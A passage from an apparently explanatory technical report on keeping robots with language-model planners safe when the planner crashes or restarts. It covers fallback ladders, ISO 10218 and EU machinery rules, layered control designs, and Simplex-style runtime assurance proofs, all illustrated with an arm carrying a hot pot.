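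Smith's distinction also applies to the pot. With the planner down, the arm's attainable state may be to freeze with the pot above a walkway. But its motors, gripper and cameras still work, and a functioning system would have put the pot down on a counter. By Smith's test, freezing above the walkway is a failure of the control system, although a far better one than hitting the obstacle. A builder who wants to meet the higher standard has to give the arm a way to set the pot down without the planner.

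### A ladder of fallbacks

Builders can rank the possible reactions by severity and use the mildest one that is adequate for the fault. For the arm with the pot, the ranking might look like this:

| Reaction | What the arm does | What has to work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Continues at 0.25 m/s or less | The policy or a stored path, and obstacle detection | Only buys time |
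| Hold | Brakes gently and stands still | Joint controller, motors, gripper | The pot may be in somebody's way |
| Retreat | Moves back along the path it came by | The above, a record of that path, and obstacle detection | Somebody may have stepped in behind it |
| Set down | Puts the pot on a surface chosen in advance | The above, a stored routine, and a check that the surface is free | Takes longest and involves the most movement |
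| Cut power | Relies on brakes alone | Brakes, and a gripper that holds without power | A hard jolt, and a restart afterwards |

At 0.25 m/s the arm reaches the obstacle in 4 s instead of 2 s, but the planner takes 20 s to restart. To avoid reaching the obstacle in that time, the arm would have to move at less than 0.05 m/s. Slowing down is useful for a brief network delay, but for a restart the arm also has to stop.

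The order of the ladder is not fixed. Retreating and setting down involve more movement than holding, so they are worthwhile only if holding is unsafe or can't last. A fault in the joint controller rules out everything except cutting power. The safest response also depends on the stage of the task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not atomic, meaning that a machine can't undo a half-finished action by cancelling it. If the arm freezes while lowering the pot, the pot may be half over the edge of the counter, and finishing the last 3 cm would be safer. Gill-Lakhowal therefore recommends that engineers define approved exit states for each action and check whether the plant's existing standards and safety functions already cover them.

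Every step of the ladder must work without the part that has failed. For example, if the planner normally chooses where to put the pot, a set-down routine that needs a location from the planner is useless while the planner restarts. If the obstacle detector runs on the same computer as the policy, a crash of that computer also rules out retreating. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant parts may share software, communication links, calibration or power. It recommends that collision reflexes, force limits and brakes operate independently of the general-purpose model, and that functions such as load support stay available when the network degrades.

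A builder can check the rule by listing the machine's possible reactions. For each component, the builder assumes it has failed and crosses out every reaction that needs it. At least one adequate reaction must remain, and the machine must be able to begin it in time.

### What ISO 10218 and the EU's Machinery Regulation require

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by committee member Matthias Umbreit, describes the changes in the February 2025 edition. The standard requires an emergency stop, a *protective stop* triggered by safety devices such as light curtains, and a *normal stop* for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift. A normal stop has to be safe, so it must not, for instance, release the load unintentionally. One purpose of adding it was to keep people from using the emergency stop for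 ordinary pauses.

By default, the protective stop has to be more reliable than the emergency stop. It must meet performance level d, a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, while the emergency stop needs only level c, which allows up to three in a million. The standard also requires a reduced-speed function that limits motion to 0.25 m/s, half the speed of the arm with the pot, and revises the rules on restart interlocks, which keep a stopped machine from starting again on its own.

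On 7 September 2026 the EU recognised the new edition of ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But this recognition is under the old Machinery Directive, which Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some documents still give the uncorrected date of 14 January; IBF Solutions lists the correction.

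The regulation (Council of the EU, 2023) distinguishes stops much as IEC 60204-1 does. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to the motors concerned. If it needs to keep the energy on for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the standstill, as Rainbow's arms do after a category 2 stop. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The regulation does not require an emergency stop device on machines where one would not lessen the risk. These provisions seem to allow a balancing robot to sit down before it switches off.

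Under the regulation, neither the loss nor the return of a network connection may lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, a stop command already given must still take effect, and no piece that the machine is holding may fall. The arm therefore must not release the pot when its link to the planner breaks, and a burst of delayed commands must not set it moving dangerously when the link returns. A broader rule requires that faults in a control system's hardware or logic not create hazards. This rule may apply if the model crashes while the network stays up, depending on whether the planner counts as part of the control system.

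The regulation comes close to requiring a watchdog for remote-controlled vehicles, which must stop automatically and immediately if they detect no "validation signal" within a specified time. It does not set the length of that time. Because it was written for human drivers, it does not clearly apply to a language model on a server. Autonomous mobile machines may have a remote supervisor, who can only stop them, start them or move them to a safe position. Even then, their own control system must perform the safety functions by itself, which is also the rule of the fallback ladder.

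A regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. The requirements concern AI that performs a safety function, so they are less likely to cover a planner if the arm can stop and hold the pot without it.

The provision on restarting matters most for a planner that returns after 20 s. In general, a machine may start, or restart after a stoppage "whatever the cause", only when somebody deliberately operates a control. But a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation therefore allows the machine to restart without a cook pressing a button each time the planner reboots, but the manufacturer must ensure that this is safe, which is difficult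 if the planner may have lost the rule about the line on the floor. Requiring a button press would be simpler, but it helps only if the person pressing it can see where the pot is and who is standing in front of it.

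## Published robot designs: which layer keeps control when the model drops out

A fallback is useful only if some layer below the planner can carry it out alone. Robot builders have divided control with this in mind since the 1980s because their planners, like language models, were slow. Their designs show what a robot does when the top layer stops responding, and where to keep the record of the job so that a restart doesn't erase it.

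### Layered control before language models

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s sensed, updated a model of the world, planned and then acted, so they could do nothing unless every step worked. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed building the controller from layers instead, each a complete behaviour. This design is known as the *subsumption architecture*. The lowest layer avoids objects, the next wanders, and the third picks a distant place and heads for it. The lower layers keep running even if the higher ones stop.

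A higher layer takes control by replacing messages inside a lower one, and each replacement lasts only for a preset time. If the higher layer stops sending, its override expires and the lower layer's own output gets through again, without a watchdog having to detect the failure.

The robot's behaviour then depends on which layer takes control next. In one of Brooks's simulations, the robot reached its last goal, received no new one and went back to wandering. With only the lowest layer switched on, the physical robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Either behaviour is fine for a robot carrying nothing in a laboratory, but for an arm holding a pot of soup, wandering would be worse than stopping.

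By the early 1990s, at least three research groups had independently arrived at a three-layer design. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) explains the division by what state each layer may keep. The last column of the table below shows what that means for a restart.

| Layer | Job | What it may remember | What a restart costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall | As little as possible, and only briefly | Very little; the sensors supply the rest |
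| Sequencer | Chooses which loop to run next | The past, such as which doors the robot has tried | The record of the job |
| Deliberator | Plans and searches | Predictions about the future | Computing time, if the record survives |

These limits exist because stored information can stop matching the world. Gat describes "running researcher syndrome", in which a robot takes a wrong turn and somebody has to chase it to press the emergency stop. Except for filters for noisy sensor readings, anything the controller stores therefore has to expire after a fixed time, which limits how long a mismatch can last. Controllers also have to detect their own failures, so that the layers above can respond.

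A language-model planner often acts as both the sequencer and the deliberator, and its context holds the job's history as well as the plan. If such a planner crashes, the robot loses both that history and some computing time, whereas one of Gat's robots would have lost only the computing time. The three-layer remedy is to keep the history in a separate program that survives the crash.

### A language model above state machines

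Several recent designs follow this pattern. The accounts below of what happens when the planner fails are inferred from the published control logic, not from experiments that switched the model off.

*LLM-Based Agentic Exploration for Robot Navigation & Manipulation with Skill Orchestration* (Syarubany, Rahmani and Widianto, 2026) describes a robot that fetches shopping from stores along a corridor. At each junction the robot reads a signboard, and a language model outputs two codes, one for the direction and one for whether to enter a store. The model never sets a speed. A *state machine* handles everything else. This is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules.

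If the model fails while the robot is driving along the corridor, the robot keeps driving and avoiding the walls. It detects the marker on the next signboard, lines up with it, stops and records the sign. It then waits until it receives a new command. If the model fails while the robot is entering a store, the robot still drives in, stops in a stable pose and grasps the item. It then backs away and carries the item to the next junction, where it waits.

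Some of the skills have time limits. For example, the skill that approaches a signboard stops the robot if the marker has been out of view for too long. But the published algorithm sets no limit on the waiting state, so the robot could stand at a junction until its battery ran out. This is harmless if the robot is holding a packet of medicine, but a robot holding a hot pot would need a second timer that makes it put the pot down.

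Restarting the model is easy in this design because the shopping list, the map and the history are stored in files. A separate program builds a new prompt from them for every decision, so a restarted model receives the same information as the old one. That program calls the model when the robot finishes recording a sign. If the program restarts after that, it needs a way to find out that the robot is already waiting.

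The design copes well with losing the planner, but not with losing the state machine beneath it. The state machine switches each skill on with a signal that stays on until something changes it. If the state machine crashed, the wall-avoiding skill could keep driving the robot past the next junction. Syarubany and colleagues ran the robot in simulation and in a real corridor, but they report the results only in general terms, without success rates.

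*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) assigns even more of the work to software below the model. The model writes a complete plan, and a conventional program called the Robot Orchestrator carries it out one skill at a time. Before each step, the orchestrator checks that the robot has the skill, that the step is next in order and that the robot's current state allows it. It also fills in information that was not available when the model wrote the plan, such as the location of a target that a drone has found and a ground vehicle must visit.

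If this planner drops out after handing over the plan, the robots can finish the job without it. If a step fails, the orchestrator halts the job and reports the failure. It also crosses off each step as soon as it authorises it, so it never silently repeats one. This would prevent the arm with the pot from making a second trip to the counter, unless the restarted planner submitted a new plan.

Liu and colleagues tested the checks on a simulated drone and ground vehicle and on a real humanoid and four-legged robot. When the planner was given more information about the robots' skills and rules, more than 20% of dispatched steps were still invalid. With the orchestrator, none were. This is good evidence for checking commands outside the model, but it concerns bad commands rather than missing ones. If the planner drops out after sending a complete plan, nothing is left to reconsider that plan.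 If the cook steps over the line halfway through, the arm carries on unless one of the orchestrator's checks covers that case.

### A separate layer that watches and recovers

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) assigns the response to failures to a separate layer called runtime governance. The planner can only propose actions. Each action belongs to a package that specifies in advance when the action may run, how risky it is and how to reverse or recover from it. While a package runs, an "execution watcher" monitors the robot, and a recovery manager can let it continue, pause it, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand over to a person. The idea comes partly from Simplex, an older design in which a simple, checked controller can override a more capable one.

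If this planner drops out while a package is moving the pot, the package keeps running under the watcher, and the recovery manager can still step in if someone comes too close or the movement takes too long. Otherwise, the package finishes and the system turns to the planner for the next step. The system might not detect the loss until then, because the signals that Qin and colleagues list for the watcher do not include a heartbeat from the planner. A builder would have to add one, along with a rule for what to do with the pot while the planner is unavailable.

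Across 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer cut the rate at which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. The watcher detected 61.3% of violations, mostly because the simulation gave it a fixed chance of detecting each one, between 30% and 90% depending on the environment and 60% on average. The trials therefore show how much a recovery layer helps at a given detection rate, but not how often a real watcher would notice a slipping pot.

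*RoboMATCH* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors movements locally but leaves recovery to the model. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, directly controls a simulated two-armed robot. Each of its replies contains a batch of movements, a maximum number of control steps and a set of conditions, such as a limit on how far the object may shift in the gripper. A small local program checks the conditions at every step. During long movements, it ends the batch at once if a condition fails or a measurement is missing.

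In a task of putting bottles in a bin, the local program cut short 41 of 155 long batches. The average score was 0.73 with this monitoring and 0.61 without it. But only the model supplies the next movement. If the model dropped out, the local program could still end a movement when the pot began to slip, but nothing would then tighten the grip or set the pot down.

A monitoring layer also has to keep working through any fault that stops the planner. In *A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics*, Liang proposes running the watchdog, the safety hold and the emergency stop on a small embedded controller near the robot's body.

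### Three contracts between layers, tested on the pot

The designs differ most in how long the lower layer must follow a command and what it does afterwards. These terms can be thought of as a contract. The table compares three contracts for the arm with the pot, which is moving at 0.5 m/s when its planner fails for 20 s. It assumes the gentle stop at 0.5 m/s², which takes 25 cm.

| Contract | What the arm does | Where the pot is after 20 s | Main weakness |
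|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed setpoints with a 20 ms timeout | Stops after 26 cm | In the air, held level | The lower layer has no next step |
| A bounded skill, "carry the pot to the counter and set it down" | Finishes the skill | On the counter | Nothing can revise the decision |
| A command with an expiry time, conditions and a fallback | Continues until the command expires or a condition fails, then starts the fallback | Wherever the fallback puts it | Depends on good conditions and a good fallback |

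Streaming gives the fastest reaction, but in practice the policy does the streaming, so the timeout doesn't fire when only the planner has crashed.

A bounded skill can make the planner's absence matter very little. If the counter is 3 m away, the arm needs about 6 s to get there and perhaps 4 s to put the pot down, so it finishes 10 s before the planner returns. But the skill must include its own obstacle avoidance, or the arm will still hit the obstacle.

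It also matters where a skill ends, because the arm may have to wait there for the planner. "Lift the pot" ends badly because it leaves the arm holding a hot pot in the air. A single skill that lifts, carries and sets down the pot ends with it on a surface, but a longer skill also keeps the arm acting on an old decision for longer.

*Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) tested expiring commands on a simulated motorway. A language model chooses a manoeuvre and attaches a time limit, conditions that must stay true, conditions that cancel it and a fallback action. For example, the manoeuvre may be valid only while the gap to the car in front is at least 12 m. The car's software checks all of this once a second. When the command is no longer valid, the software switches within one step to a fallback that it computes with fixed formulas.

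With GPT-5.4 mini, the calls needed for a decision took about 4 s. Commands valid for 1 s therefore expired about 3 s before the next decision was ready, while a 4 s limit just covered the gap. A 12 s limit covered it easily, but the car's average speed fell from 73 to 50 km/h, which Qiu and Schotten attribute to outdated decisions.

The car had no collisions at any setting, but this is weak evidence of safety because there were only ten short runs per setting, and models that drove without the expiry system had no collisions either. The main version also calls a second language model to apply each command, so a network failure could cut off both models at once. Qiu and Schotten ran a variant without that call, as a diagnostic, not a usable driver. The variant had no collisions when run with three of the five models, crashed in one of ten runs with a fourth, and failed completely with the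 fifth, a small model.

A time limit alone works badly on the arm. Gentle braking has to begin within 1.5 s, so a command could last no longer than that, and a planner that takes several seconds to decide would leave the arm stopping after every command. To avoid this, the planner could issue a command valid for 8 s, as long as there is at least 35 cm of clear space ahead and nobody has crossed the line. The arm needs 25 cm to stop, which leaves 10 cm to spare.

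This command also passes the cook's rule to a lower layer that doesn't restart with the planner. This works only if that layer can measure what the rule refers to. Qiu and Schotten's conditions can use only the gap ahead, the time to a collision and how far the scene has drifted from the forecast. A kitchen robot would need a detector for people near the line, running on a computer that keeps running when the planner stops.

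Like the age check on setpoints, the time limit should count from when the camera captures the image. If the planner takes 4 s to decide, a command with an 8 s limit has 4 s left when it arrives. If a network fault delays the command by another 5 s, it will have expired before it arrives.

A builder can combine the three contracts by having the planner's expiring command start a bounded skill, which streams setpoints to the joints and has its own short timeout.

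### When the lower layer's reaction is wrong

A lower layer can react quickly partly because it uses so little information, but this also means its reaction may be wrong for the task. Gat quotes Ralph Hartley, an early critic of subsumption, who found that very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Gat's own robot, Alfred, had this limitation too. It was the only robot to complete a coffee-delivery event at a 1993 contest, but its control layer could not steer around an obstacle directly ahead because it had no basis for choosing left or right. The control layer left that choice to the sequencer.

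Even standing still can be the wrong reaction. If the planner fails while the arm is pouring soup, freezing leaves the pot tilted, and the soup keeps running until the bowl overflows. Setting the pot down on the nearest free surface can also be unsafe, because that surface could be a plastic chopping board or a burner that is still on, and a depth camera would show either one as flat and empty.

One solution is for the planner, while it is still working, to send a fallback with each command, which the lower layer stores before the arm moves. For the trip to the counter, the fallback might be "set the pot down on the trivet at the left end; if the trivet is occupied, hold the pot level". For pouring, it would be "tilt the pot upright and hold". The lower layer should not start a command without a usable fallback, much as Qiu and Schotten's software discards any forecast with a missing or malformed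 field.

AESOP, a system summarised in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), uses language models to select a fallback after something unusual has happened. Because it makes this choice after the event, it can't select a fallback if the language model is the part that has failed.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a model that handles images and text runs during normal operation and looks for places to retreat to, such as empty flat roofs where a drone could land. This can take several seconds, so the robot does it in advance and stores the coordinates. When an alarm goes off, conventional software plans a path to a stored place and avoids areas that a fast check classes as hazardous.

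The fast check compares descriptions of the surroundings with a list of dangers that a language model wrote earlier. Ganai and colleagues tested it on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. Averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, it was right 90% of the time with the best of three text-comparison models and 66% with the worst. A slower reasoning model, asked about each scene, was right 87% of the time at best. Preparing the list in advance therefore need not reduce accuracy, but accuracy depends heavily on the model doing the comparison.

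The image model also sometimes suggested landing spots near people or cars, and a good spot may no longer be free by the time the robot needs it. The arm should therefore check that the trivet is clear before lifting the pot and again before setting it down. The planner also has to update the fallback as the arm moves, because after 2 m the trivet behind it may be further away than the counter.

Either an engineer or the planner can write the fallback. Qin and colleagues' packages come with a declared recovery, which an engineer can test once rather than before each use, but it can't account for the current scene, such as bread on the trivet. A fallback written by the planner can, but it will be untested. A sensible division is for the engineer to supply a few tested fallbacks for each skill and the planner to choose one and fill in the location. The lower layer then checks that the arm can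 reach that location.

This arrangement protects the pot when the planner stops responding, but it is much weaker when the planner has lost part of its context, because the same planner registers the fallback. If the planner has lost the cook's rule, it may well choose a trivet on the far side of the line.

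## Mathematical results: how long a machine can go without its controller

Control theorists have ways to calculate how long a machine can go without a working controller before it is too late for any fallback to keep it safe. Their proofs hold for any kind of failed controller, including a language model, but they assume an accurate description of the machine and its surroundings.

### The Simplex architecture

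The proofs build on the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A *main controller* performs the machine's task and may be too complex to verify. A simpler *backup controller*, which engineers can verify, only keeps the machine safe. A *decision module* sits between these controllers and the motors. It checks every command from the main controller and either passes it on or sends the backup controller's command instead.

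The main controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Without having to work out what was wrong with the pilot, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

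The decision module has to determine which states the machine can still recover from. A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *S* is the set of admissible states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 mph. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. The *recoverable set*, *R*, therefore contains only the states from which the backup controller, if it takes over now, will keep the machine in *S* from then on.

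For the arm with the pot, the state is the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v* towards it. If the backup controller brakes at rate *a*, the state is recoverable when the braking distance, *v²/(2a)*, is at most *d*. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set of a ground rover similarly. With 1 m of room and braking at 2 m/s², the arm is recoverable at any speed up to 2 m/s. If it brakes at 0.5 m/s², gently enough to keep the soup in the pot, the limit is 1 m/s. The recoverable set therefore depends on the backup controller as well as the machine, and gentler braking makes the set smaller.

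Under the switching rule, the decision module predicts the machine's state at the end of the control cycle if it follows the main controller's command. If that state is in *R*, the module sends the command to the motors. If it is not, or if no command has arrived, the module sends the backup controller's command instead. At 0.5 m/s with a 50 ms cycle, the arm covers 2.5 cm per cycle and needs 6.25 cm to stop under hard braking, so the module lets it continue at that speed as long as it starts the cycle at least 8.75 cm from the obstacle.

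The safety proof is an induction over control cycles. Suppose the machine starts a cycle in *R*, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep it safe from then on. If the main controller's command goes through, the next state is in *R* because the decision module has checked that it will be. If the backup controller's command goes through, the next state is in *R* because the backup controller can still keep the machine safe from there. A machine that begins in *R* therefore never leaves it, and because *R* contains no unsafe states, the machine stays safe.

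This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore change the controller without repeating the safety proof. This is useful if a company replaces its language model every few months.

### Restarting the whole computer

The induction requires the decision module and the backup controller to run in every cycle. Some early designs ran all three parts on one computer, so an operating system crash stopped the backup controller too. One remedy is to give the backup controller its own computer. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) proved that a single computer can be enough if it restarts quickly. The proof extends an earlier result, by several of the same researchers, that covered machines with linear equations of motion.

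The computer sends nothing during a restart, and Jagtap and colleagues assume that the motors keep following the last command they received. A crash can happen in any cycle, so any command could be the last one before a restart. The computer may therefore send only commands that the machine can safely follow for an entire restart.

This rules out some commands that look harmless, such as a motor force that brakes the arm at 2 m/s². The arm stops after 0.25 s, but if the force stays on, the arm then accelerates backwards, and the pot reaches 1.5 m/s in that direction 1 s after the command. A position command avoids this, but it needs a joint controller that keeps running.

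Jagtap and colleagues express the requirement with three conditions. Let *c* be the length of a control cycle, *r* the restart time, and *x(t)* the state after the machine has followed one fixed command for time *t*. They look for a set of states *I* such that, from each state in it, the backup controller can find a command with these properties:

1. After one cycle, the machine is in *I*: *x(c)* ∈ *I*.
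2. After one cycle and a restart, the machine is also in *I*: *x(c + r)* ∈ *I*.
3. The machine stays admissible throughout: *x(t)* ∈ *S* for all *t* from 0 to *c + r*.

The first condition covers a normal cycle, and the second covers a cycle that ends in a controller crash. The third rules out cases where the machine ends up in a good state but hits something along the way. The decision module applies the same conditions to the main controller's commands. The induction works as before, except that each step can end after time *c* or *c + r*.

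A hardware watchdog triggers the restart. The program that sends motor commands compares cycle numbers to check that the decision module and the backup controller have both produced output in the current cycle, and it resets the watchdog only if they have.

The backup controller also has to act at least once after every restart. A held command is safe for one restart, but if the computer crashed again before sending a new command, the old one would stay in force through a second restart, which the conditions don't cover. Jagtap and colleagues therefore assume that the computer doesn't crash again for a time *r* after it has booted. This assumption excludes a computer stuck in a loop of crashes, which is quite possible if the cause of the first crash is still there. In the first cycle after a restart, the decision module always chooses the backup controller, because the restart has erased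 the previous command, which the module needs to predict the machine's next state.

They tested the method on a laboratory helicopter, a two-motor rig whose fans must not hit the surface below. By loading only the software that the controllers needed, they cut the restart time from seconds to under 250 ms, with a control cycle of 50 ms. They then caused seven kinds of fault. The decision module handled three of them (missing, extreme and degraded commands) without a restart. The other four, including a frozen operating system and a reboot, made the computer restart. The helicopter stayed within its safety limits each time and then carried on. They ran the same kinds of test on an inverted pendulum, but simulated the pendulum itself.

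These tests are good evidence that the method works on real hardware, but the helicopter is a simple machine with a fast computer. Calculating its set *I* took four hours on a laptop. To ensure safety between sensor readings, the researchers also had to tighten the limits, cutting the permitted pitching speed by more than 90%. For machines with nonlinear equations, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, and an arm with six joints has at least twelve. A longer restart also shrinks *I* and can leave it empty. The builder then has to loosen the safety limits or find a computer that restarts faster.

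### Calculating a safe restart time

A faulty controller may send harmful commands, which is worse than sending none. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) assumes that an attacker may take over the computer and send any command the motors can carry out. A separate hardware timer restarts the computer at intervals, and each restart reloads clean software from read-only memory. Before each period of normal operation, the computer calculates how long the machine can safely run on software that an attacker may control.

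The calculation uses *reachability*, which means working out every state the machine could get to. Let Reach(≤ *t*, *x*, *C*) be all the states that the machine could pass through within time *t*, starting from *x* under controller *C*, and let Reach(= *t*, *x*, *C*) be those it could be in at exactly time *t*. *U* is the untrusted controller, *B* the backup controller, and *D* the time until the next restart is complete. The waiting time is safe if, for some further period *T*:

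1. No command can make the machine unsafe before the restart is complete: Reach(≤ *D*, *x*, *U*) ⊆ *S*.
2. The backup controller can then keep it safe for time *T*, wherever it has ended up: Reach(≤ *T*, Reach(= *D*, *x*, *U*), *B*) ⊆ *S*.
3. By the end of that time, the machine is in the recoverable set: Reach(= *T*, Reach(= *D*, *x*, *U*), *B*) ⊆ *R*.

The proof considers each time at which an accident could happen. The first condition rules out an accident before the restart is complete, and the second rules one out during the time *T* that follows. After that, the machine is in *R*, where the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

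The laboratory helicopter could safely wait at most 1.23 s before a restart, and less when it was low or descending. A simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30 °C could wait up to 6,235 s, or about an hour and three quarters, because a warehouse warms up slowly. The helicopter's computer took 390 ms to reboot, and it restarted so often that its main controller was available only 64.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the warehouse.

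For the arm, the time available before braking must start depends heavily on the assumed worst case. Suppose the faulty controller speeds the arm up at 2 m/s² for time *t* before the backup controller starts braking at the same rate. The total distance is 2*t²* + *t* + 0.0625 m, which reaches 1 m at *t* = 0.48 s. If the joint controller, in the lower layer, limits the speed to 0.5 m/s, the available time is almost four times as long, which gives the backup controller more than an extra second to react.

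### How long the arm can wait, and what this means for the planner

If the arm keeps moving at its current speed, the longest tolerable silence is the time it takes to reach the point where braking must begin:

*t* = *d/v* − *v/(2a)*

For the arm, this gives the limits used so far, 1.875 s before hard braking and 1.5 s before gentle braking. The table shows what different restart times would require if the arm could brake hard only after the restart.

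| Restart time | Comparable system | Highest speed with 1 m of room | Room needed at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | The small processor in Jagtap and colleagues' tests | 1.56 m/s | 0.19 m |
| 0.39 s | The helicopter computer in Abdi and colleagues' tests | 1.37 m/s | 0.26 m |
| 10 s | Abdi and colleagues' assumption for a computer running Linux | 0.10 m/s | 5.06 m |
| 20 s | The arm's planner | 0.05 m/s | 10.06 m |

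At its normal speed, an arm that waits for its planner would need 10 m of clear space ahead, which is longer than most kitchens. Halving the planner's restart time would still leave it far too slow, so the arm's safety can't depend on the planner's return. If the backup controller and the decision module run on a separate computer, the planner's restart time no longer affects the calculation. The planner could then be away for 20 s or 20 minutes, as long as the arm can keep holding the pot.

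Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this arrangement for machines that use large AI models. They separate capability from authority, so the model proposes what to do, but its commands reach the machine only while a monitor confirms that the safety conditions hold. The paper is a research agenda with no new experiments, but the arithmetic for the arm supports this separation.

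The restart time of the lowest computer, however, matters a great deal. If the decision module runs on a general-purpose computer that takes 10 s to boot, the arm depends on that computer almost as much as it would otherwise depend on the planner.

### Checking a backup plan before each step

Classical Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. Verification is feasible for braking in a straight line, but harder for carrying a pot around a person and setting it down. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its decision module checks individual backup plans while the machine is running, so neither the main controller nor the backup has to be trustworthy.

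At each step, the main controller proposes a command. The backup controller adds commands that should then bring the machine to safety. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the machine stays admissible while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. If the new sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored sequence.

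The induction is now on the stored plan. The machine starts with a permanently safe plan, such as standing still. After each step, the rest of that plan is permanently safe from the new state, and only another permanently safe plan can replace it. The machine therefore always has a safe way to continue, whatever the two controllers produce. If a controller produces nothing, the decision module can assume a default after a set time.

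This resembles the arrangement in which the planner sends a fallback with every command, but improves on it by having conventional software simulate the fallback before the arm moves. For the trip to the counter, the stored plan might be to brake at 0.5 m/s² and then stand still, which the arm can do for as long as its motors have power. The same plan fails the check for pouring if the simulation includes the liquid, because the pot would stay tilted.

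In one simulation, twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived, staying at least 1.724 units apart against a required minimum of 1.7. In another, fifteen F-16s crossed a circle with a smallest separation of 1,500.5 feet against a required minimum of 1,500. Margins this small are possible because the simulated aircraft flew exactly as the decision module's model predicted, but half a foot would be negligible in real flight.

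The check can also be fast enough for a robot. For seven robots with bounded errors in sensing or movement, it took about 2 ms on a laptop.

### Handing control back

In the traditional design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over, so the arm would never deliver its soup. Phan and colleagues add a rule for switching back to the main controller. This rule has to be stricter than the rule for switching to the backup, or control could flip back and forth many times a second. One version simulates the main controller for a number of steps and returns control only if the backup would not have to take over again during that time. A simpler version waits until the machine is far enough from the boundary where the backup would take over.

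Safety doesn't depend on the details of this rule, because the decision module still checks every command after the handover. Phan and colleagues also run the main controller, a neural network, in *shadow mode* while the backup controller is in charge. The machine doesn't carry out the network's commands, but the system uses them to retrain the network.

After a prompt gentle stop, the arm stands still about 0.7 m from the obstacle, far from any boundary. The simpler rule would return control to the planner as soon as it restarted, even with an empty context, because the rule checks the arm's position and speed but not the planner's context. Shadow mode could help here, though Phan and colleagues did not test this use of it. The restarted planner could propose its next few steps while the arm holds the pot, and other software or a person could compare them with a stored record of the job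 before the arm moves.

### How well the assumptions hold

All of these proofs depend on a model that predicts how the machine will move. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured what happens when that model is slightly wrong. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while they deliberately made its main controller faulty. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking ahead one 50 ms control cycle was enough to keep the robot within that limit, and the largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 m.

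On the real robot, looking one cycle ahead failed in every configuration, and the robot strayed as far as 11.4 m from its path. Looking ten cycles ahead worked in most configurations. Only a look-ahead of fifteen cycles, or 0.75 s, kept the robot within its limit in every configuration. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Fifteen cycles worked in these tests, but the proof does not guarantee that it will work on wet pavement.

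Hobbs and colleagues state that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real machine differs significantly from its model. A builder can allow for bounded errors by planning for the worst case, but each allowance shrinks the recoverable set. The next table changes one assumption at a time for the arm with the pot.

| Situation | Longest tolerable silence |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.88 s |
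| The arm brakes only half as hard as the model predicts | 1.75 s |
| The obstacle is 10 cm closer than the camera shows | 1.68 s |
| The faulty controller accelerates the arm at 2 m/s² | 0.48 s |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s | 0.26 s |

At this low speed, errors in braking and distance have little effect, because the arm travels most of the metre while waiting rather than braking. But bad sensing can be much worse than a 10 cm error. Zheng and colleagues describe software that reasons correctly from a model of the world that is missing a pedestrian. If the camera doesn't detect a glass door, the decision module will approve a movement that hits it.

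A restart also makes sensing harder. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the machine's full state. They note that software can usually reconstruct missing parts from past states and actions, though with errors, but a restarted computer has lost that history. It can read the arm's joint angles immediately, but it can't tell from one camera image how the soup is sloshing.

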